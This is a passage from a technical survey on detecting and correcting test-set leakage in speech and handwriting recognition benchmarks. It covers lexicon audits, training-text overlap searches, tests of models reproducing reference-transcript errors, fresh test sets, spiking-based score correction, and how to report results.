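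Repeated use of the test set is another leak that all levels share. Yu and colleagues did exploratory runs on the test images and, during training, logged accuracy on the few test words that also occur in the training data. Any choice influenced by these early results would affect the results with every lexicon, including the one with no added words. Comparing the lexicons can't reveal this effect, but testing on a new set of transcribed documents could.

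## Finding unplanned leakage and estimating its effect

An investigator studying an existing recogniser can't choose how much test information it received and has to infer the amount from whatever its developers make available. That may be the word list, the training text, or only the running system.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon audit | The word list, ideally with its history | Entries that probably came from the test | Many newer systems have no word list |
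| Overlap search | The training text | Test items with a match in that text | Misses altered copies and flags common phrases |
| Behavioural test | The running system and the test recordings | Outputs that the sound doesn't explain | Learned transcription habits look similar |
| Fresh test set | New transcribed material and a clean system for comparison | An estimate of the inflation | The new material may be harder |
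| Spiking | The developer's help before training | A corrected score | Light contamination is hard to detect |

### Auditing the lexicon

An auditor starts by finding out where each lexicon entry came from and when someone added it. Entries older than the test transcripts can't have come from them. If the developers kept no record, the auditor can remove from the lexicon every word found in the sources they name, such as a published dictionary and the training transcripts, and compare the remaining words with those in the test transcripts.

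The subtraction is needed because a surname that occurs in both the training and the test transcripts could have come from the training transcripts alone. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on a training collection for language models, applies the same rule to 13-word sequences, discarding any that also occur in the benchmark's training part before searching for leaked test items.

A misspelling that the lexicon shares with the test transcripts is much stronger evidence than a correct word. Suppose the test letters mention Ardnamurchan, a Scottish peninsula, and the transcriber once typed "Ardnamurhcan" by mistake. The lexicon contains both spellings. By Bayes' rule,

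odds of a leak afterwards = odds before × P(entry | leak) / P(entry | no leak)

A lexicon copied from the transcripts would contain both the correct name and the misspelling, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio is 1 for each. If 60% of lexicons of this size built without the transcripts would list the correct name, finding it multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.7 and raises an initial probability of 1% to 1.7%. If one in 1,000 such lexicons would contain the misspelling, finding it multiplies the odds by 1,000 and raises the same initial probability to 91%.

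The auditor should estimate the figure of one in 1,000 from data. A rough way is to swap letters in the same way in other place names and count how many of these artificial slips the lexicon lists. A common mistake such as "recieve" is poor evidence because it turns up in many lists built from web text. The two texts may also share an error for an innocent reason. The same transcriber may have made the same slip in the training data, or the transcribers of the test may have used the lexicon to autocomplete long names and so copied the error from the lexicon into the test. The auditor can usually tell from dates which way the error was copied.

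Correctly spelled rare words can be evidence of leakage when there are many of them. Suppose 200 words in the test letters occur in none of the named sources, but the lexicon lists 150 of them. For another box of letters from the same archive, it lists 40 of 210 such words. The difference between 75% and 19% coverage is hard to explain unless the compilers saw the test letters or had another source on the people in them.

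Once the auditor has a list of suspicious entries, they can easily measure the effect by removing those entries and rerunning only the search, with the network frozen. The resulting rise in WER probably overestimates the effect of leakage somewhat, because someone compiling the lexicon without the test set would have found some of the words anyway. Restoring the words that appear in a source such as an older gazetteer gives a fairer comparison.

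### Searching the training text

Many current recognisers have no lexicon to audit, but an investigator with access to the training text can search it for the test transcripts. The simplest method is to search for identical strings. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index that makes this practical for 45.6 terabytes of public text. The paper splits each test item into overlapping 50-character pieces and labels the item "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces occur in the text, and "suspicious" if between 20% and 80% do.

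Their search is case-sensitive and requires every character to match. It would miss many speech transcripts unless both texts were first normalised in the same way.

The result also depends heavily on which text one searches. For SQuAD, the set of questions about encyclopedia passages, 2.8% of the sampled items were dirty in the Pile, 40.1% in a larger filtered web collection, and 2.7% and 33.0% in two web crawls from early 2025. Tests also become contaminated after publication. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had no dirty items in the Pile but 5.5% in one of the 2025 crawls.

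Searching for short word sequences (n-grams) can find copied text even when the rest of the sentence differs slightly. Shorter sequences catch more altered copies but also produce more accidental matches. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of language models, used sequences of eight tokens for questions instead of the default five. It also gave rare sequences more weight than common ones, required short items to match more closely, and removed documents that scored at least 0.85 out of 1.

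Short items cause most of the false alarms. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) reports a test in which a 13-word search flagged 22.83% of the items, but both the question and the answer had a match in only 2.08%. All 46 questions with an exact match had at most 12 words and were generic titles like "Copy an array". In a speech test, "thank you very much" would produce the same kind of false alarm.

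MinHash, the method that the LibriSpeech researchers used to find whole books, looks for documents with a high Jaccard similarity. It reduces each document to a fingerprint of numbers, and each number agrees between two documents with a probability equal to their similarity s. *RefinedGAW* (2026), on German academic web pages, uses 112 numbers in 14 bands of eight. Two documents become a candidate pair if all eight numbers agree in at least one band, so

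P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), on Polish texts from before 1918, uses eight bands of eight. Both searches set a nominal threshold of 0.8, but neither has a sharp cut-off there. The table gives the probability of finding a pair, in per cent.

| Similarity | 14 bands | 8 bands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 21 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 56 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 92 | 77 |
| 0.9 | over 99.9 | 99 |

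With eight bands, the search misses nearly a quarter of the pairs exactly at the threshold. Using 14 bands finds more of these pairs but also returns many below the threshold. In *RefinedGAW*, only 19% to 67% of the sampled candidates reached a similarity of 0.8, depending on which collections the researchers compared. Candidates therefore need a second check.

Jaccard similarity is also the wrong measure for finding a sentence inside a book. A 20-word sentence has 16 five-word pieces. If a novel has 100,000 such pieces and includes the sentence word for word, the Jaccard similarity is only 0.00016. Containment, the share of the shorter text's pieces that occur in the longer one, is 1. After *Wieszcz-XIX* had removed near-duplicates with MinHash, a containment test showed that 180 of 2,944 sampled documents (about 6%) were still at least half contained in the training text. Containment is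 therefore the right measure for recordings of old books, which appear in many editions and anthologies.

A lower threshold misses fewer copies but raises more false alarms. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a study of face recognition, points out that a missed overlap leaves the error rate too low, while a false alarm only makes the test a little smaller. That would favour a low threshold.

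However, a low threshold is safe only if the items it wrongly flags are random. In text, they are mostly short, common sentences, which recognisers usually get right, so removing them raises the WER even if nothing has leaked. One way to choose a threshold is to compare the labels it produces with human judgement. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, two annotators labelled 180 claims as contaminated or not, and the better of two similarity measures agreed with them on 82.2% of the claims at its best threshold.

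The usual way to estimate the effect is to score the system again without the flagged items. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) does this, removing every item that shares 13 consecutive words with the training text. Because the flagged items may be easier or harder than the rest, the investigator should also test a system that never had the leaked text. If removing the same items changes that system's WER just as much, the change comes from the items' difficulty.

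Overlap searches rarely find reworded copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) collected training items that pose the same programming problem as a test item in different words. No standard method removed more than 6.5% of them. Reworded copies probably matter less for recognition, where the score depends on the exact words. Even for question answering, the evidence is mixed. Late training on reworded items raised scores in several of their experiments, but a *Hubble* model whose main training included paraphrased test questions failed to answer the originals.

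If the training text is secret, outsiders can only search public collections that it may include. A match makes leakage plausible, but finding none is only weak evidence against it. A developer's assurance that no test items leaked isn't proof, because screening can miss them. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test, word for word, in the training data of Olmo 3, although its developers had screened for test items. They could find these items only because the data is public. The developers have since fixed the error.

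### Repeating mistakes in the reference transcripts

A system's output can give evidence about undisclosed training data. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* reports that Whisper transcribed the title music of Swiss broadcasts as "Untertitel von SWISS TXT", a subtitling company's credit line. Nobody speaks those words, so Whisper's training data very probably included subtitles containing them.

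Mistakes in a test's reference transcripts allow a more systematic check, because a recogniser that follows the sound would not be expected to repeat them. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) applied this check to 11 open speech models in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*. They work for Hume AI, which sells speech models and, in *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, offers to evaluate those of other companies. The company therefore has a commercial interest in doubts about public tests. However, none of the 11 models is Hume AI's, and the code is public.

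They mainly used VoxPopuli, a test set of English speeches from the European Parliament. Four models transcribed the clips, and the researchers counted a mistake in the reference transcript wherever all four agreed on the same correction. This gave 1,113 mistakes in 745 clips, affecting about 3% of the words. Human annotators had independently made 93% of these corrections. When the researchers tested one of the four models, they relied on agreement among the other three.

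The table shows the percentage of these mistakes that each model reproduced. In the second condition, the researchers added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of each clip. The last column covers new parliamentary recordings from June 2026, whose references contain their own mistakes.

| Model | VoxPopuli | Conversation added | New recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 6 | 12 |
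| Canary-Qwen | 23 | 5 | 15 |
| Granite Speech | 21 | 20 | 12 |
| Higgs Audio | 21 | 3 | 17 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 5 | 19 |
| Parakeet | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Moonshine | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Voxtral Mini | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Kimi-Audio | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The first six models also have the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, while the others are at 6.5% or above. Reproducing errors in the reference transcripts contributes to that lead. If 3% of the reference words are wrong, a model that reproduces 30% of those errors will have a WER about 0.8 points lower than an otherwise identical model that reproduces 2%.

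*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, gives the output of 11 models for a clip in which the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President" but the reference omits "Thank you". Six of the models omitted it too. The researchers then synthesised the full sentence in different voices. Five models still omitted "Thank you" with a copy of the original speaker's voice. Only Phi-4 did with the voice of a parliamentary speaker recorded after the models' training, and none did with a generic voice.

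The same pattern held more widely. When 707 of the mistakes were synthesised in a generic voice, Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen, Parakeet and Granite Speech each reproduced less than 2% of them. The drop does not seem to be explained by synthetic speech being clearer than recordings from a debating chamber, because synthetic copies of the test speakers' voices gave results close to those of the real recordings.

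Lebryk and colleagues also silenced numbers in the recordings. On LibriSpeech, the models that most often supplied the right number anyway did so in 30% to 40% of cases. Only some numbers are partly predictable from the rest of the sentence. In one published example, a model supplied the silenced year in "the 2011 draft budget". When the researchers compared real VoxPopuli clips with the same sentences in new speakers' voices, only Cohere Transcribe and Canary-Qwen recovered significantly more numbers from the real clips.

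Another test used spellings that sound alike. VoxPopuli uses "Mr" where LibriSpeech uses "Mister", and six models matched each dataset's spelling more often than expected by chance. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), another Hume AI paper, calls this a broader but less severe form of fitting to a test.

### Test items or transcription habits?

These results don't establish that any model trained on the test transcripts. VoxPopuli has a large training set that developers may use freely. If its transcripts also leave out opening thanks, a model can learn to do the same whenever a recording sounds like the European Parliament. That wouldn't be test-set leakage, but the reported WER would still understate the errors for anyone who wants every spoken word.

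Several findings favour this explanation. In the commonly used copy of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also occur in the training part, yet the six high-scoring models reproduced 22% of the mistakes for those speakers and 26% for the rest. Phi-4 repeated mistakes just as often on the new recordings, whose transcripts it can't have seen. The researchers also used 22 clips that open with a courtesy to find a single pattern of internal activity that marks a recording as VoxPopuli-like. Removing this pattern from three of the models eliminated about nine tenths of the repeated mistakes of every kind, which one general habit explains better than hundreds of separately memorised transcripts.

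Other findings are harder to explain by habit. Learning a rule about courtesies wouldn't lead a model to write "in a position" where the speaker said "in a role", or to supply the number that belongs in a silent gap. The dependence on test speakers' voices also suggests that some models learned something narrower than a parliamentary style. Lebryk and colleagues say they don't know how the behaviour arises in training. A sharper test would score predictable mistakes, such as missing courtesies, separately from one-off errors that can't be derived from the training part.

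A system can lower its WER substantially by learning the wording and spelling habits of a test set's reference texts, without recognising speech any better. In the Swiss German study, where the system turns dialect into written Standard German, the best fully retrained model had a WER of 25.6%. The study attributes only 13.8 points of this to real errors and the rest to valid alternatives in tense, word order or spelling. A system that had learned which alternatives the reference texts use could avoid much of the remaining 11.8 points.

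### New tests from the same source

A new test that nobody can have trained on gives a more direct estimate of inflation, provided that it resembles the old one. The simple estimate is the WER on the new test minus the WER on the old one. If the new recordings are noisier or mention more unfamiliar names, however, the WER rises without any leak. A second system that certainly had no access to the old test shows how much harder the new one is:

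inflation ≈ (new WER − old WER) for the suspect − (new WER − old WER) for the clean system

Suppose the suspect system's error rate rises from 5% to 9% and the clean system's from 8% to 10%. The estimated inflation is two points, half of the suspect system's four-point rise. This assumes that harder material adds the same number of points to both error rates. If it instead multiplies both by the same factor, 1.25 here, the suspect system should have reached 6.25%, and the estimate is 2.75 points. When the systems differ greatly in quality, it is best to report both estimates.

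The new parliamentary recordings of 2026 show why the comparison system matters. Lebryk and colleagues followed VoxPopuli's original collection procedure and found the same typical reference errors. Yet Whisper, Moonshine, Voxtral and Kimi-Audio repeated these errors more often on the new recordings, by 4 to 12 percentage points, so the two tests differ in some way, perhaps in the accuracy of the panel's corrections. Cohere Transcribe's rate was 18 points lower on the new test than on the old one. Because the other systems' rates rose, this drop, if anything, understates its dependence on the old test.

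For WER, new recordings from an old source have a further drawback because they mention people and events that could not have appeared in any model's training data. Organisers can avoid this by collecting all the material at once and keeping a random half secret. Any difference in difficulty between the halves is then due to chance, and the resampling methods for paired results can estimate its likely size.

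A secret test that doesn't resemble the public one can't provide this estimate. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced about 30 hours of private test recordings for a speech recognition ranking. They include scripted and conversational speech in American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian accents. The public tests contain other kinds of speech, so a higher WER on the private recordings doesn't measure how much leakage improved the public scores. The recordings came from two data vendors that also sell training data. Hugging Face asked them not to give these recordings to clients, but concedes that training on similar data could still help a model. It leaves the private results out of the default average.

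### Correcting a score by spiking the training data

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose a statistical correction for cases where an investigator knows that some test items leaked and has no fresh test. Developers have to prepare for it before training by deliberately inserting some test items into the training data, at random and in known numbers, and keeping others out. After training, they measure how familiar each of these items looks to the model, for instance from the probabilities of the item's least likely tokens. They then fit a two-parameter curve to these scores and use it to convert the familiarity of any other test item into a probability pᵢ that it leaked.

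The simplest correction gives less weight to items that probably leaked. With yᵢ = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

corrected score = Σ (1 − pᵢ) · yᵢ / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

This works if the leaked items are as difficult as the others. If the hard ones leaked, giving them less weight leaves a test that is too easy. The combined estimator therefore replaces suspicious answers with a prediction qᵢ, the probability that the model would have been right without the leak:

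corrected score = (1/n) · Σ [pᵢ · qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) · yᵢ]

To obtain qᵢ, the researchers use another language model's confidence in the correct answer and calibrate it on items known to be clean. Suppose three items have p = 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and q = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and the evaluated model gets only the first two right. The raw score is then 67%, the weighted score 53% and the combined score 48%.

Checking a correction requires knowing the score without contamination. The *Hubble* models make this possible because each contaminated model has a twin trained in the same way without the inserted items. Wei and colleagues used the pair with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. They repeatedly drew 500-item tests in which 30% of the items had leaked, and compared the corrected score with the twin's. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice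 test of general knowledge. The last two columns cover heavily repeated items that were easy or hard for the clean twin.

| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy items leaked | Hard items leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Weighted | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

When medium or heavy contamination affected items at random, the combined estimator removed most of the error. When the leaked items were easy, it made the error much larger, because it discounted correct answers the model would have given without the leak. When the leaked items were hard, an error of 15 points remained. A developer usually doesn't know which case applies.

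The familiarity score barely detects a test item that leaked as a single copy. Given one leaked and one clean MMLU item, it ranks the leaked one higher 56% of the time with one copy, 79% with 16 copies, and practically always with 64 or more. But a single copy also inflates the benchmark score least.

Spiking with ten examples was enough to calibrate the weighted estimator, but predicting the missing answers took several hundred. Developers may not have to give up any test items, because a curve calibrated on inserted Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well on heavily contaminated MMLU items as one calibrated on MMLU itself.

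The simulation was easier than a real case in some ways. All the leaked items were exact copies, whereas real leaks include other editions and partial quotations. The simulation also used the twin's own answers for clean items, which removed the random differences between two training runs.

Wei and colleagues tested only language models. For a recogniser, the weighted estimator could use the number of word errors eᵢ and reference words nᵢ in each utterance:

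corrected WER = Σ (1 − pᵢ) · eᵢ / Σ (1 − pᵢ) · nᵢ

Familiarity might be harder to measure here, because clear audio makes nearly every word probable, as in the LibriSpeech experiment. Scoring the transcripts with the language model alone would avoid that problem. If the recogniser's developers inserted nothing before training, there are no items known to have been randomly inserted or left out to calibrate on, and a fresh test with a clean comparison system is the better choice.

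## How to report results that depend on a lexicon

If developers always reported where their word list came from and how they used the test data, auditors would have much less to investigate. Readers could also judge whether a WER of 7% is what to expect on the next box of letters or applies only to the box already tested.

### What to disclose

The example entries in this table describe an invented handwriting recogniser for an archive's letters.

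| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Source, size and date of the lexicon | 120,000 words from a 2019 dictionary and the training transcripts; unchanged since March 2026, before anyone transcribed the test letters |
| How strictly the search enforces it | Only listed words allowed; numbers and punctuation free |
| OOV rate on the test | 80 of 2,000 running words (4.0%), ignoring capitals |
| Test information used | None in the main result; the test word list in two oracle runs |
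| Test items left out | None |
| Training text of the language model | The training transcripts and 300 million words of old newspapers |
| Tuning | Search weights tuned on ten other letters, separately for each lexicon; two earlier runs on the test letters |
| Known overlap | The newspapers printed three of the 40 letters; WER without those three is 16.9% instead of 16.5% |
| What nobody could check | The network started from a public model with undocumented training images |

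"Test information" includes transcripts, tags and other labels, word lists for single items, and the positions of missing words. If test items that contain unlisted words were left out, the report should say so, because leaving them out lowers the WER much as a leaked list does.

A report should state whether its out-of-vocabulary (OOV) rate is a share of running words or of different words. The share of running words helps a reader estimate how many errors the missing words cause, while the share of different words can be several times higher.

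A full account of a lexicon's source includes any changes the developers made to it. For example, unreported filtering of a tag lexicon improved one English tagger's score by about 18 points.

Authors should also fill in the entries where they have nothing to report. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether they looked for overlap and found none or never looked. "The training text is secret and its developer gives no overlap figure for this test" is an acceptable entry.

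### A model results table

System A is one of the two recognisers in the invented comparison on 40 letters. When it has a lexicon, it can output only words in that lexicon. The table gives its results in per cent at each level of a graded-leakage comparison, with 95% intervals from resampling the letters.

| Level and lexicon | OOV rate | WER | 95% interval | Error rate on the 1,920 dictionary words | Error rate on the 80 other words |
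|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | – | 24.0 | 20.9 to 27.3 | 22.7 | 55.0 |
| 1: general dictionary | 4.0 | 16.5 | 14.1 to 19.1 | 13.0 | 100 |
| 3: dictionary and the 80 missing words (oracle) | 0 | 12.0 | 10.0 to 14.2 | 11.6 | 22.5 |
| 4: test words only (oracle) | 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 to 8.5 | 6.9 | 10.0 |

The last two columns divide the test words the same way in every row, by whether the general dictionary contains them. An inserted word counts towards the group it belongs to. If the groups changed with the lexicon, the last column would be empty at levels 3 and 4, and readers couldn't see what happened to the 80 words. The intervals apply to each WER separately, so a claim about the difference between two rows needs its own paired interval.

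*The Third International Chinese Language Processing Bakeoff* (Levow, 2006) used a fixed division of this kind for a later round of the word-segmentation contest. It counted a word as OOV if the training text did not contain it, even in the topline run, which used a dictionary of the words in the test set. On the City University of Hong Kong corpus, the simple matching program found 0.9% of the OOV words with the training dictionary and 99.3% with the test dictionary.

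Separate figures for listed and unlisted words also help a reader whose own material has a different OOV rate. In the closed track on Microsoft's corpus, two systems tied with an F-score of 0.937. One, from the Tung Nan Institute of Technology, found 98.1% of the listed words and 16.3% of the unlisted ones. The other, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found 94.3% and 64.0%. If v is the OOV rate of some new text, then

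expected recall = (1 − v) · recall on listed words + v · recall on unlisted words

At Microsoft's OOV rate of 3.4%, the first system has the higher recall, 95% against 93%. The two have equal recall at an OOV rate of 7.4%, and above that the second system's is higher. The contest included another corpus with an OOV rate of 8.8%, for which the formula predicts a recall of 91.6% for the second system. Its actual recall was 92.2%. The first system was not entered for that corpus, so its predicted recall of 90.9% is untested.

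### Rewriting a misleading claim

An abstract about system A might include this sentence:

> System A has a word error rate of 7.0% on historical letters, with 52% fewer errors than the previous best system.

Both numbers are correct. But the 7.0% comes from the run with only the test words, and the previous best system, B, had its 14.5% with a general dictionary. An accurate version is longer:

> System A has a word error rate (WER) of 16.5% on 40 historical letters (95% interval 14.1 to 19.1), and system B has a WER of 14.5%, using a general dictionary that predates the test transcripts and lacks 4.0% of the test words. In an oracle run limited to the words of the test transcripts, the WER is 7.0% for A and 11.0% for B.

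The record has disappeared. The condition has to stand next to the number, because many readers see only the abstract.

### Which comparisons are valid

Two error rates are directly comparable if both systems ran on the same test items at the same leakage level, with the same scoring rules. Even at the same level, one general dictionary may lack 0.5% of the test words and another 4%, so if the systems use different dictionaries, the dictionaries' OOV rates should appear beside the error rates.

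A comparison across levels can still be informative if the author states the difference in level. It can sometimes even show which of two different systems is better. If a system without the test words outperforms one that has them, it would very probably also do so on equal terms. The character-based recogniser's lower character error rate on the Rodrigo manuscript is one example. The inference isn't certain, because extra words on a list can also cause errors.

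Relative error reductions across levels are especially misleading, because readers tend to apply them to their own material. The reduction is 1 − (new WER / old WER). For the claim about system A, the ratio splits into two factors:

7.0 / 14.5 = (16.5 / 14.5) × (7.0 / 16.5) = 1.14 × 0.42 = 0.48

With the same dictionary, A makes 14% more errors than B, which gives the factor of 1.14. The factor of 0.42 is the effect of the leaked list on A. If an archive has a WER of 20% with B, switching to A with an ordinary dictionary would probably raise it to about 23%, although the archive might expect it to fall below 10%.

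Kumari and colleagues' relative reduction on the IAM handwriting collection is 43% with the test-text dictionary but only 16% with their largest one.

Even when both systems are tested at the same level of leakage, the percentage reduction in errors may not hold in ordinary use. Suppose a better network corrects 20 of system A's errors with either lexicon. That is 6% of the 330 errors A makes with the general dictionary, but 14% of the 140 it makes with the test words. The same improvement looks more than twice as large because the leaked list has already removed many errors that the new network doesn't affect.

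### When an oracle condition is justified

The best argument for a lexicon that contains every word in the test set is that it separates the recogniser's performance from the dictionary's coverage. Otherwise, a laboratory whose dictionary happens to contain more of the test's surnames will have a lower WER for reasons unrelated to its network. Scheidl and colleagues' comparison of decoders had a similar purpose.

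To cover every test word, adding the missing words to a full dictionary is better than using a list of only the test words, which removes most of the competing words. Often the experimenter can avoid the leak entirely by giving every system the same general dictionary and reporting the error rate on listed words, although unlisted words will still cause some errors in neighbouring words. An oracle run is justified if the claim is about a component, such as the decoder. The label should limit the result to that use, such as "oracle lexicon (dictionary plus all test words), for comparing decoders only".

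An oracle run can also show whether a kind of information could help in principle. In *Investigating Transcription Normalization in the Faetar ASR Benchmark*, Peckham, Ong and colleagues (2025) studied speech recognition for Faetar, a minority language of southern Italy with no standard spelling. They asked whether knowledge of likely word sequences could improve recognition when there is very little transcribed speech. To get as close to an oracle as possible, they trained the language model on the test transcripts.

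The phone error rate, which counts wrong sounds instead of wrong words, fell only from 31.6% to 30.3%, and the WER rose from 80.4% to 84.3%. Peckham and colleagues concluded that the fixed word list had produced the small gain and that the language model often led the system to the wrong word. A disappointing oracle result like this is more informative than a good one, because if a language model built from the test text hardly helps, one built the same way from other text is unlikely to do better. But Peckham and colleagues don't present the experiment as a rigorous test of language modelling, and a stronger type of model might give a different result.

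They also clearly labelled the test set in the results table as "LM Train", meaning the language model's training data, so readers are unlikely to mistake the figure for a held-out score.

Some real systems, such as a phone with a contact list, have much of the vocabulary in advance. A run with the real, untrimmed list isn't an oracle condition, and it needs a label that describes the list, such as "contact list saved before the recordings; covers 96% of the names spoken".

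An oracle list is a reasonable substitute if the real lists exist but are private. The experimenters should then state in the label how they made it, for instance "simulated contact list: every name spoken, plus 500 others". They should also run a version with some of the spoken names removed, since real lists have gaps.

Researchers may also keep a lexicon that covers the test set so that new results remain comparable with old ones. This is a good reason to include the old condition, but not to leave out others. Ji and colleagues set a good precedent by doing a second run with a broader language model.

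Government-backed evaluators make a similar distinction in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated tests of language models from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They say scoring should always be the same for every system, but the conditions under which a system produces its output may depend on the test's purpose. A lexicon is one of those conditions. The old run therefore needs a label such as "2015 protocol, vocabulary covers the test", and supports claims about progress on that benchmark, not about accuracy on new text.

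### Open and closed tracks

Contest organisers set rules on what information entrants may use. In the closed track of the 2006 segmentation contest, groups could use only information found in the training data they received. Levow gives outside word counts, part-of-speech information and name lists as examples of what this rule excluded. In the open track, groups could use any outside data but had to specify it in their system descriptions. All runs had to be fully automatic, and no group could test on a corpus it had used before.

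The requirement to specify resources is weaker than the rule in the first contest, in 2003, when open-track entrants had to explain how much each source contributed. A list of five dictionaries doesn't show which of them produced the gain, or whether a better algorithm did.

Four groups entered both tracks on Microsoft's corpus. The table gives each group's best run in each track, and the last four columns give the percentage of words found.

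| Group | F-score, closed | F-score, open | Unlisted words, closed | Unlisted words, open | Listed words, closed | Listed words, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France Telecom R&D Beijing | 0.954 | 0.979 | 57.5 | 83.9 | 96.9 | 98.5 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 0.940 | 0.968 | 17.5 | 62.4 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Peking University | 0.963 | 0.974 | 61.2 | 67.5 | 97.6 | 98.8 |
| Shenyang Institute of Aeronautical Engineering | 0.926 | 0.942 | 55.4 | 70.6 | 93.6 | 94.6 |

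All four did better with outside data, but not in the same way. Harbin's whole gain in recall came from words missing from the training text. France Telecom's recall rose by 2.5 points, but only about 0.9 of those came from missing words, so its outside data evidently also helped with words that were in the training text. A group would have to rerun its system with each resource removed in turn to find out which one was responsible.

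Comparing one group's entries in both tracks is also the fairest way to measure how much outside data helps, because the best open and closed systems usually come from different groups. Levow regretted that so few groups had entered both.

*The CIPS-SIGHAN CLP 2010 Chinese Word Segmentation Bakeoff* (Zhao and Liu, 2010) reports 32 pairs of closed- and open-track scores from eight systems. Outside resources raised the F-score in only 14 of the 32 pairs, though they raised recall on out-of-vocabulary (OOV) words in 23. On literary texts, the F-score of one system from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications dropped from 0.946 to 0.905. Its recall on OOV words stayed about the same, but its recall on in-vocabulary words fell from 95.4% to 89.9%. Its outside resources may have followed different rules for dividing words. A system's open-track score is therefore not always an upper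 limit on its closed-track score.

The closed-track rules of 2010 were more detailed. They banned outside corpora, dictionaries and lists (including lists of characters typical of names), rules written by hand, and tools trained on outside data. Systems could still distinguish Chinese characters, letters, digits and punctuation. The general rule allowed training on any data that the organisers provided. Read literally, this includes the undivided test text, which entrants had for two days before the deadline. The 2006 wording excludes the test text because it mentions only the training data.

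Both contests published 95% intervals that are too narrow because they were calculated from the number of test words as if each word were independent. Zhao and Liu also misapplied theirs by concluding that all the systems differed significantly from each other. Two closed-track systems on the literary texts had the same F-score, 0.919, and recalls of 91.6% and 91.7%, each with a margin of 0.3 points.

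### A withdrawn "constrained" label

The Faetar benchmark, which began as a shared task, also has two tracks, a constrained one that bars outside resources and an unconstrained one that allows them. The organisers published results for reference systems in each track for entrants to beat. They listed one of these systems, built with the speech toolkit ESPnet, as constrained, with a phone error rate that was far too low.

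Peckham and colleagues explain that the figure came from a different, unconstrained model. The benchmark's phone error rate was 30.5% for unconstrained systems and 56.7% for constrained ones, which shows how much the outside resources matter. Most participants were interested in the constrained track, and some hesitated to submit because they couldn't beat the incorrect number. The organisers corrected the documentation and the leaderboard, and wrote that any circulating papers with the old label "should be destroyed".

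The organisers had attached the label to the wrong run. Although nobody had leaked test data or broken a rule, the effect on other researchers was much the same as if an unconstrained system had been passed off as constrained. It is safer for the software to write the label into the results file, along with the name of the model and the resources it loaded, than for someone to add it later while preparing a table.

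### Reporting overlap with training text

In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) make the most specific proposal for language models. They argue that any developer who publishes results on a public test should either release the training data or report how much it overlaps with that test and how the overlap was measured. Developers could choose their own method, much as statisticians are expected to report confidence intervals even though no single body prescribes how.

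The researchers checked the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Nine developers met the standard. Four of them had open training data, and five had published an overlap analysis or a description of how they had filtered the data. Three of the nine met the standard only after the researchers contacted them. The other 21 developers, including Google, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft, did not meet it. The count is now two years old, and those models have successors.

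A developer could meet the standard and still report an unreliable score, because Zhang and colleagues judged only whether its method was public and specific enough, not whether the method was good. GPT-4 met the standard, but they also use it as a warning. OpenAI had claimed that GPT-4's result on a set of programming problems was free of contamination, but the model later turned out to solve ten out of ten older problems and none of the more recent ones.

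They also tried to get developers to use the same tests and the same software for measuring overlap. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but most developers had little incentive to take part. Figures from different developers are therefore hard to compare, and a lower overlap may just mean a stricter definition of a match.

A single percentage also doesn't show what kind of text matched. Matches in the Pile, a public text collection, included leaked exam questions, quotations from books and news, and stock phrases such as "please feel free to give me a call". For a speech test, it would be more useful to report separately how many utterances come from books in the training text and how many merely contain a common phrase.

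Some test designers add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find and remove the test from their training data. This does little to keep the text of an audiobook-based test out of training data, because ordinary copies of the books don't contain the marker.

### Checklists and official guidance

The *REFORMS* checklist applies more directly to lexicons. It requires researchers to explain how they kept the test set out of data preparation and model building, how they dealt with duplicates shared by the training and test data, and why each input is legitimate for the task. A lexicon taken from the test transcripts would fail the first and last of these requirements. The checklist is voluntary. Kapoor and Narayanan's survey of leakage in published research predates the checklist, so it can't show whether the checklist has helped.

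In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated tests of language models and AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as preliminary and voluntary, and NIST invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing and running a test, and analysing and reporting the results.

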